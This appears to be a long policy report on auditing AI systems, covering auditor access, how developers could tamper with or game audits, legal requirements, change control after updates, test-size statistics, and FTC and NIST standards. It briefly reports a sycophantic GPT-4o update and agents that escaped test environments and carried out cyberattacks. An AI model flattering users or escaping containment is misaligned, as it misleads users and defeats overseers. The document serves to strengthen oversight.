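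These experiments are too limited to base legal requirements on. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each and learned from artificial data. In all three tasks, the probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often won't have. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, so the results don't show how much computing power an auditor needs to run a frontier model through long tasks. The auditors never received weights, training data or documents, and they couldn't choose their next query based on the last answer. Auditors with better methods might learn more from the same resources.

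The results suggest that different audits need different levels of access. A company that refuses to let an auditor inspect the internals of its hiring model could reasonably offer a very large number of queries instead. That offer would not help if the auditor worries that the company is tampering with the answers.

### How a company can make its model look fairer

Suppose a lender's model would approve 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor tests the model over the internet, and the company recognises the auditor's account. For 15 of the rejected women, the company returns the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model would approve. The auditor counts 55 approvals among the women and reports a ratio of 0.92. Every answer came from the real model, but the deployed system still rejects 60% of women.

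Companies have easier ways to cheat. A developer who knows the auditor's test cases can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. A company can submit a different version from the one its customers use, or add an instruction against discrimination that their version lacks. If the company supplies records of past decisions, it can choose a sample that looks fair, the weakness one of New York's bias auditors described. For dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can choose to report only tests run with its safeguards on, which makes the system look less dangerous than it would be after someone finds a way round them.

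An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the test cases secret and sending some of them through ordinary customer accounts. If the same applicant gets different answers through the auditor's account and a customer's, the company has to explain why. The auditor can also compare the test results with logs of real decisions. A single mismatch proves little, though, because a model's replies can vary randomly.

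It is much better for the auditor to run the model directly, on hardware the company can't secretly interfere with. The auditor can then repeat any query and no longer has to use a probe to guess whether an answer is genuine. The company could still hand over the wrong weights, so the auditor would need to check on the company's servers that customers are using the audited weights, with the same filters and instructions.

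In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could replace some of this trust by letting a company prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must first become more efficient for large computations. A proof would also not show that the company uses that model for everyone else.

### What the law lets auditors see

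The U.S. Senate's AI Civil Rights Act would require companies to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that the auditor has "all necessary information" for an accurate and effective evaluation. But the bill doesn't mention weights, activations or even a right to query the algorithm. An auditor could write much of the required report from the company's own documents. In a dispute, the company would argue that the information it withheld wasn't necessary.

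The bill's rules on leaving out trade secrets and personal data apply only to public disclosure, so they give the company no explicit right to withhold that material from the auditor.

Illinois has gone further for frontier developers with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). This access is subject to reasonable security protocols, and audits begin in 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

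The right to unredacted documents is valuable because a developer would otherwise decide which passages the auditor can read. But a developer and an auditor could easily disagree about whether "materials" includes the model itself. A developer might say that policies, records and interviews are enough because the audit checks compliance with the act, while an auditor who needs to know whether a safeguard works would want to test it.

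The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models applies to companies that sign it and covers evaluations, not full audits. It calls for "appropriate" access, information and time, according to Charnock and colleagues. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

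Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to clarify what "appropriate" means. The first is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models. The second adds some internal access and substantial information, for significant jumps in capability. The third gives full access and comprehensive information, for step changes in capability or when a release depends on the result. The match between these levels and the code's wording is their own interpretation.

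The proposal is clearer than the code, but it is partly circular. A company needs to know how capable a new model is before it can decide which level applies, and the outside evaluation is supposed to help establish that. If the company misses a new capability in an update it considers minor, that update could get the weakest review. One solution would be to let the evaluator demand the next level when early results look worrying.

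Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. For a hiring audit, a rule could set a minimum number of queries and require outcome records for the applicants. For an audit of protection against cyber misuse, a rule could require the company to provide the helpful-only model, let auditors switch filters off, and share its own test reports. These requirements would go out of date, so it would be better for a regulator or standards body to write them than a legislature.

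### Secrets, privacy and stolen models

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Training data and customer logs can contain personal information. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another.

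Some of these fears are less persuasive as reasons to treat auditors differently from staff. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly recruit researchers from competitors, so employees may spread more know-how than auditors do. Companies also have a reason to resist deeper access because it might expose weak safety work. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

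An auditor can study a model without taking a copy of its weights. The company can keep them on its own servers and provide an interface through which the auditor runs attacks, reads activations and fine-tunes the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It isn't completely secure, because some values an auditor might request, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the company object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections. That person would need to be independent of the company, or the company could block any test it disliked.

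The auditor could also develop its tests on a mock model and mock data, then send the finished code to the company to run on the real ones. This protects the weights and the people in the data, but the auditor has to trust the company to run the code honestly. Running the code in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the operator, would reduce the need for that trust. However, current arrangements require all the parties to be online at the same time, which makes long tests awkward.

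On-site review is the simplest option for the most sensitive material. Auditors work at the company, on its machines, and leave without copies. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Companies can also give auditors temporary accounts, limit each person to the files they need, and record everything they open. An embedded evaluator would have this kind of access continuously. The drawbacks are that company staff must spend time supervising and that the company controls the building, the machines and often the schedule.

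Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to a few members of the audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For information too sensitive to share even that way, they suggest giving the auditor a summary or analysis written by an AI system. Such summaries could work for thousands of pages of logs, but they might leave out an important passage. The auditor should at least be able to choose the questions and check a random sample of summaries against the originals.

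Redaction from the public report is easier to justify, because the auditor has still seen everything. It becomes a problem when the company alone decides what to remove. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI could decide this alone in METR's review of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. A fairer arrangement would let the company propose redactions and have the auditor state publicly how much was removed and whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

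Testers whom no company has hired may face legal action for looking for faults. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would legally protect good-faith safety research and auditing by people who follow established practices. That condition is meant to keep thieves from escaping liability by claiming to be researchers. The AI Civil Rights Act contains only a narrow exception, under which its ban on discrimination would not apply to the use of an algorithm solely for good-faith security research or for an audit that the company requested. It would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service.

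## How can an audit stay valid when the model keeps changing?

An audit describes the system the auditor examined, which a frontier developer may change within days. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be too slow and expensive. It is more practical for the auditor to state the conditions each finding depends on, agree with the company on tests for routine changes, and do a new review when a change breaks a condition or falls outside the agreement. It is hard to decide which changes need a new review, because small ones have had large effects.

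### What can change

A developer can retrain a model, which may change its behaviour on almost any task. The developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. The developer can give the model new tools, such as a web browser, or new permissions, such as the right to send emails without asking anyone.

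An audit can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because people start using the model differently. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and the company had not made that use a primary focus.

OpenAI wrote that post to explain a failed update. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that was noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

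OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

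In spring 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes that harmed Claude Code, its tool for writing software:

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make replies faster | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
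| 16 April | Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that all three problems were in the software around the models. The Decoder reported that they didn't affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. An auditor monitoring only the API would therefore have missed all three.

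Records from real use can reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Staff were using different builds from the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes, according to InfoQ (2026). Stella Laurenzo, who was outside the company, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims but closely matches the symptoms she described.

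Neither case involved a dangerous capability. But a company could weaken a safeguard in the same ways, and users would be less likely to complain if a chatbot became too willing to help them.

### When to assess

The best time to prevent harm is before release, when the company can still hold the model back. An auditor can then look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Auditors should review the most capable models before staff start using them, since an internal version may have fewer filters and more access to the company's systems. But an auditor can't see before release how the public will use the model, and several kinds of pre-release testing can all miss a fault, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

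Audits at fixed intervals suit things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or semiannual reviews of governance, safety culture, security and incident response. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An annual audit is a poor way to find short-lived faults, though. The bad version of GPT-4o lasted about five days, and Claude Code's three problems appeared and were fixed in under seven weeks. An auditor who arrived months later could still ask why each company's release process had not caught them.

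Other reviews follow a trigger, such as a training run, a new version or an incident. The auditor checks whether the company applied its controls and whether its decision to go ahead was reasonable. In OpenAI's case, a reviewer could have learned before launch that the expert testers had doubts. Such a review depends on somebody recognising the trigger, which is difficult when the company expects a change to be minor.

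Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring for the fastest changes, much as banks already monitor their credit models between validations. Software would log changes to the system, test its behaviour repeatedly and alert the auditor if a result fell outside an agreed range. It could reveal within hours that somebody had switched off a filter. But monitoring detects only what somebody has decided to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy.

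### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding specify the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a material change violated one of these conditions, the finding would lapse, or drop to a lower grade pending review.

Suppose an auditor concludes that a company's safeguards block almost all requests for help with biological weapons. That finding might depend on particular weights, a particular filter, and customers being able to reach the model only through the company's servers. If the company exempts a large customer from the filter, the finding no longer covers that customer. If it publishes the weights, the whole finding lapses, because anyone could run the model without the filter. After a smaller change, the safeguards might still be adequate, but readers would know that no auditor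 had confirmed it.

This approach has precedents. Organisations with information security certificates must keep their controls working continuously, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an oversight body run a public website showing each frontier company's recent audit conclusions, and update them after material changes. This would be much more useful to customers than a PDF that stays online long after the audited version is no longer in use.

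The company usually learns about a change first, and it has a reason to call the change minor if a lapsed audit finding would alarm customers. How well an auditor can check this depends on the grade of audit. At AAL-1, the lowest of the four grades in a paper by Brundage and colleagues, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and the conclusions don't last long. At AAL-2, the auditor verifies that it is examining the system the company has deployed. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring over several years, with certificates that degrade automatically. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment begins soon, but they call that date uncertain.

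### What counts as a material change?

Under the U.S. Senate's AI Civil Rights Act, a "material change" to an algorithm would trigger a new preliminary evaluation, which the company could limit to harm that might result from the change. Contracts between developers and deployers would also have to include a method for notifying deployers of material changes. But the bill doesn't define "material change." The FTC could define it by rule but wouldn't have to.

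If the threshold is too low, every patch needs an evaluation. A vendor that edited its hiring tool's prompt once a week would have to do 52 preliminary evaluations a year, and many would lead to an audit because harm is nearly always plausible in hiring. Frontier models would cost more to audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest grade, costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so auditing each one at that grade would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

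If the threshold for a new audit is too high, harmful changes go unaudited. A rule that covered only new models would have missed the GPT-4o update and the problems with Claude Code. Small changes could also add up to a large one without any of them crossing the threshold.

Under the bill, the company would decide whether a change was material. If it decided that the change wasn't, it would not have to do an evaluation or send the FTC anything, so this decision would leave less evidence than a finding of no plausible harm, which does go to the FTC. The bill should at least require companies to log the changes they considered immaterial, so that an auditor could check a sample. It already requires a public log of material changes to the company's disclosure statement.

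The size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Adding a few details about the employer can open gaps between groups, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed, while a complete retraining might leave those gaps almost unchanged. It would be better to define a material change partly by its effect, such as a shift of more than two points in any group's selection rate. New uses, tools and permissions should always count as material, because existing tests may not cover them. The company would then have to test every change, but software can run those tests for much less than an audit costs.

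### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software. Manufacturers generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would slow improvements to software that learns from new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore created predetermined change control plans. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change consistent with an approved plan.

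FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It describes how it will develop and test each one, including the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes for approving devices.

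One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the model still detects real emergencies almost as well as the original. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it, update the label and tell users. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise that ability, it needs a new submission. This is true even though nothing has got worse, because the plan contained no tests for predictions.

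The manufacturer must also follow the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. That change would also need a new submission. Departing from a plan can generally make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a court injunction or seize the product.

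This approach would work well for a hiring tool. The vendor and auditor could agree that the vendor may switch to a newer model if the tool's scores still predict job performance and no group's selection rate falls by more than a set amount. Their agreement would not cover adding video interviews.

A plan for future changes, like those the FDA reviews for medical devices, would work less well for a frontier model. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. A frontier model has no specific intended use, and one round of retraining can change thousands of behaviours. The developer could still have a plan for narrower changes, such as tightening a filter or shortening the system prompt. For retraining, the plan could set limits on dangerous capabilities and require a new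 review if any test result crossed them. The auditor should keep some of these tests secret.

Enforcement would also be weaker. A device maker that breaks its plan has to deal with a regulator, whereas a frontier developer that broke a private agreement with its auditor might lose only the audit finding.

### How many test cases does a comparison need?

Any rule based on effects needs enough test cases to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the audited version of a model fails 1% of tests, and the auditor wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 2%. The auditor uses the conventional 5% significance level, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real.

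For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent test cases needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 test cases per version. The old version would fail about 23 on average, and the new one about 46. With only 500 cases per version, the auditor would miss the doubling about three times out of four.

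Detecting a change in the failure rate between versions takes far more tests when failures are rare. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from 0.2% takes about 23,500 cases per version, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 200. Automated graders can score thousands of short replies, but it would be much harder to run thousands of long cyberattack exercises or have a biologist read thousands of replies.

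The auditor can save effort by giving both versions the same cases. In the best situation, where the new version fails every case that the old one failed plus some others, about 800 cases are enough. The saving shrinks if failures vary randomly from one run to the next. Reusing cases for every update also gives the developer more chances to learn them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so that an auditor can detect whether a developer has trained a model on them.

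Frequent testing causes false alarms. If a company releases 12 harmless updates a year and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to have changed the failure rate. After one bad result, the auditor should therefore run more tests before declaring that a finding has lapsed.

Slow deterioration is easier to miss. Suppose five updates each raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 2%. With 2,300 cases, an auditor who compares each update with the version just before it has at most about a 10% chance of detecting each increase. Comparing the fifth update with the version the auditor first examined would give an 80% chance of detecting the whole increase. The FDA's intensive-care example also uses the original device as the comparison.

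The burden of proof is also better placed in that example, because the intensive-care manufacturer has to show that its new version isn't worse than the original by more than a set margin. A small, inconclusive test therefore counts as a failure. An auditor who only checks for a significant difference may find none because they ran too few tests.

### One model's year

In this invented example of how the different checks could fit together, a frontier model's developer and auditor have agreed on a change plan, and each finding has stated conditions.

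| Month | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| January | Staff start using the model for research | Review before internal use, covering capabilities, permissions and protection of the weights |
| March | Major public release | Full review of the model and its safeguards before release |
| April | The developer shortens the system prompt | Agreed tests on about 2,300 cases for each main failure, with no new review if the results stay within limits |
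| June | The developer blocks a new jailbreak | Immediate release, then the agreed tests within days |
| August | Retraining improves coding, and cyberattack scores cross an agreed limit | New review of the cyber findings before release |
| October | The model gains permission to make purchases | New review of the deployed system before release, although the weights are unchanged |
| November | Monitoring shows a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm | Triggered review of whether the safeguards suit this use |
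| December | Nothing changes | Annual audit of governance, security and the year's log of changes |

The findings about cyber misuse lapse after the August update, but other findings can continue if the model passes the relevant tests and their conditions still hold, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. In December the auditor checks a sample of the changes that the developer treated as routine. If some of them weren't routine, the auditor should tighten the plan for the following year.

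### Urgent fixes and the auditor's role

A company might object that these checks would delay security fixes, which would be a serious problem if every change needed prior approval. OpenAI limited the damage from its sycophantic model by editing the system prompt on a Sunday night. Waiting for an auditor would have left users with the worse version for longer.

The plan should let a company release an urgent fix first and test it afterwards. The tests are still needed because a hurried fix can cause a new fault. Returning to a version the auditor has already examined should need even less review, if the filters and tools around it haven't changed. The FDA's guidance prompts manufacturers to consider in advance when they would restore an earlier version. To stop a company from calling ordinary updates urgent, the plan should define an emergency narrowly, set a deadline for the tests, and have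 the auditor count how often the company uses the exception.

Continuous assessment could also draw the auditor into the product team. An auditor that attends every release meeting and helps choose the fixes would later judge its own advice. This risk is greatest for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Setting the conditions and pass marks in advance reduces the risk, because the company can then make routine changes without the auditor's approval. The auditor should report when a result falls outside the limits and let the company decide how to fix it.

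## What standards would auditors apply, and what do the FTC and NIST supply?

Setting audit criteria in advance helps only if evidence can show that a company has failed them. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about whether "the developer manages risk responsibly", and nobody could show which of them was wrong. "Before customers get any release, the developer tests whether it can help with cyberattacks" is a better criterion, because a single untested release would violate it.

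Two US federal agencies could help supply such criteria. The FTC can take companies to court over false claims, but it has no general standard for AI audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical guidance, has published a lot about AI. But it can't enforce its guidance, and little of it contains a pass mark.

### Processes, thresholds and promises

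A process standard tells a company what steps to take, and a performance threshold sets a result that its system must achieve. An auditor can also hold a company to its own published promises. A company can fail any of these, but each can miss something important:

| Criterion | Invented example | How a company fails | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard | Test every release for help with cyberattacks and record the results | It skips a test | Terrible results, properly recorded |
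| Performance threshold | Give useful help with none of 3,000 test requests | The model helps once | Dangers that the test doesn't cover |
| Company's own promise | "We will switch off any model that attacks a real network" | It leaves such a model running | Anything the company never promised |

A company's own promises are the easiest audit criteria to obtain, and some state laws use developers' safety frameworks this way. But more detailed promises give a company more ways to fail, so this approach favors companies that promise little. Thresholds make companies easier to compare, although somebody has to justify the number. An auditor needs a required process to ensure that the test happens and a threshold to determine whether the result is acceptable. Promises are most useful when they commit a company to more than the process and threshold require.

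### How a false safety claim could become a deception case

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

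Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to parents and advertises that it blocks 99% of requests for advice on self-harm. The company tested only single messages, and its staff know that the figure falls to 80% in long conversations. The FTC would ask how parents understood the claim, whether the company had good evidence for it, and whether the claim influenced their decision to buy. An auditor would test the chatbot against the advertised claim, and the resulting report could serve as evidence.

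The FTC brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The agency alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

A claim such as "we take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove, so companies have a legal reason to be vague. The FTC could also struggle to show that a sentence deep in a technical safety framework influenced consumers. It usually can't seek a fine for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if a company later breaks an order, so the terms of its settlements are important.

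### What happened when the FTC ordered privacy assessments

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook shows that a company can pass an outside assessment while a serious problem goes unreported. The order required Facebook to set up a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years, according to PwC (2018). Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported.

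Facebook also shaped the criteria. Facebook (2018) described its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC's 2017 report, as quoted in Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge*, found the privacy controls effective "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) describes such an attestation as an assessment that relies on assertions.

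PwC's favourable opinion covered the two years to February 2017. *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that Facebook knew at the time that a data-mining firm had improperly obtained private data from millions of users.

In the first assessment, in 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had little evidence that it checked what device makers told it when they applied for access to its data. Facebook responded by changing the criterion it was assessed against, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

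PwC eventually found that Facebook had not effectively implemented the required safeguards, in an assessment covering 2017 to February 2019, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The FTC settled its own charges in July 2019 for $5 billion. The data scandal had been public for more than a year by then, so the assessment gave no early warning.

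A new order in 2020 changed the terms of Facebook's assessments. The next assessor, Protiviti, stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, as the order required. According to MLex, Protiviti based its evaluation on NIST principles and reported gaps and weaknesses. This suggests that outside criteria and independently gathered evidence help assessors find problems. But PwC had also found serious failures under the old terms once Facebook was under public scrutiny, so the new terms may not explain the whole difference.

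### The Rite Aid order

The FTC came closest to an AI testing standard in its 2023 case against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain falsely accused customers of shoplifting after its facial recognition misidentified them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had not regularly tested the technology's accuracy after deploying it or tracked false matches. It also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on data security. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

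The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). It also set conditions for using facial recognition after the ban, and for other biometric surveillance, such as systems that recognise customers by voice or gait.

Rite Aid would have to test each system before use and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions close to actual use. It would measure the error rate, identify the causes of errors, and check for statistically significant differences by race, sex, age and disability. A separate written assessment would cover the training data, the staff's training, the neighbourhoods where the system operated, and what could happen to a customer after a false match.

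The order also required Rite Aid to stop using a system if it lacked "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs were likely to be accurate. Rite Aid also had to stop if it had reason to believe that errors risked substantial injury or discrimination and changes to its programme had not dealt with the risk in time. A company can fail these criteria, although the order set no maximum error rate.

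However, Rite Aid would do all this testing and assessment itself. The order required an outside assessor only for information security, so it did not require an independent audit of the AI. For the security assessment, the FTC had learned from cases like Facebook's:

- A senior FTC official had to approve the assessor.
- No finding could rely primarily on management's assertions.
- The assessor had to identify the evidence, explain why it was sufficient, and state how many hours each team member worked.
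- The assessor had to give the FTC relevant documents on request and could not withhold them as trade secrets.

Those terms would suit an AI audit equally well. But the order applied only to Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025, before the facial recognition ban ended. The order is therefore a useful template, but it gives no evidence that its AI testing programme would have prevented errors.

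### The FTC changes course

In September 2024 the FTC sued Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, as part of a campaign against harmful uses of AI, and it finalized a settlement later that year. On 22 December 2025 it cancelled the settlement order. According to Inside Privacy, the agency concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the FTC to review all such orders, according to the agency's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

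Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI practice unfair. That would make unfairness claims a poor tool for preventing rare disasters, because a developer with weak safeguards may not yet have harmed anyone. The FTC could still bring deception cases, and Wiggin and Dana note that it said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

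In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a new theory of deception, asking for comments on a policy statement about companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological objectives. The agency argued that such distortion could mislead consumers who expect accurate and objective answers. According to Spencer Fane (2026), ordinary errors would not violate the law, but a company could still violate it by overstating how rarely its system makes them.

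In the proposed statement, the FTC also argues that federal law can override conflicting state AI laws. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had replaced in May. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that a company does not deceive anyone merely by complying with a state law.

This dispute matters when a bias audit finds that a hiring model scores women lower and the vendor retrains it. The vendor may see the retraining as removing an error, while the FTC might see it as undisclosed steering. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor would be safer if it told customers about the adjustment and kept evidence that the scores still predicted job performance. An audit standard should require both regardless of that theory.

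### The FTC investigates AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It also includes METR, the non-profit evaluator, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

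The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. If the internal records contradict the marketing, the FTC could have a deception case. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company.

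An FTC investigator can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, which an auditor usually can't. But the agency chooses its targets and often acts after something has gone wrong. Its priorities also depend on very few people. In December 2026 it had only two commissioners for its five seats, both Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

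The AI Civil Rights Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the FTC a larger role in writing the rules. The agency could add to the fields the bill covers and extend it to other kinds of software. It could also require more information in the auditor's evaluations and impact assessments, and more checks in the developer's annual review.

But those powers would not oblige the FTC to set a maximum error rate, a minimum impact ratio or a test method. Auditors and companies could therefore still disagree, as Upstart and its monitor did, about how much accuracy a company must give up to reduce a difference between groups.

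### NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. It groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions. For a company that builds a résumé screener, they would work roughly like this:

- **Govern:** The company decides who is responsible for the screener's risks, writes its policies and trains its staff.
- **Map:** The company records what the screener is for, who will use it, whom it could harm, and how much risk the company will accept.
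- **Measure:** The company tests the screener's accuracy, security and fairness, and tracks how these change in use.
- **Manage:** The company decides whether to release the screener, which risks to deal with first, and what to do if it fails.

The framework can reveal neglected subjects, such as when a company has tested its screener for bias but never decided who can switch it off. An auditor could also use the framework's outcomes as headings for an investigation, but would find it harder to determine whether the company has achieved each one.

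For example, Measure 2.6, the outcome on safety, calls for the company to evaluate the system regularly and to demonstrate, among other things, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The framework doesn't set that tolerance and leaves it largely to the company.

Suppose two companies sell the same model, and each has set its own limit on how often it may give useful help with ransomware. In a test of 3,000 requests for such help, the model gives it 12 times (0.4%). The company with a limit of 0.5% passes and the one with a limit of 0.1% fails, although its model is no more dangerous. The auditor also has to decide whether testing once a year counts as "regularly" and whether 3,000 requests show anything about how criminals would use the model.

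A standard could turn this outcome into a pass-or-fail rule. Before each release, the developer would have to send 3,000 secret ransomware requests to the version customers will use, with its filters on. The model would fail if graders found that even one reply gave useful help, as defined in a published scoring guide. A model that passed could still give useful help on about 0.1% of ransomware requests, even if the test requests resembled real ones.

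That rule is much easier to audit, but it would be useless for a hospital's scheduling software and doesn't cover biological weapons. NIST wrote one framework for every industry, so it couldn't attach a test like this to each outcome. Somebody has to write those tests for particular uses and risks.

### NIST's guidance on generative AI and testing

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 kinds of risk, including false answers, breaches of privacy and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions.

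One of these actions is to test regularly whether users can get round a system's safety measures. An auditor could fail a company that had never run such a test. But the profile doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how skilled the attackers should be, or what success rate is too high.

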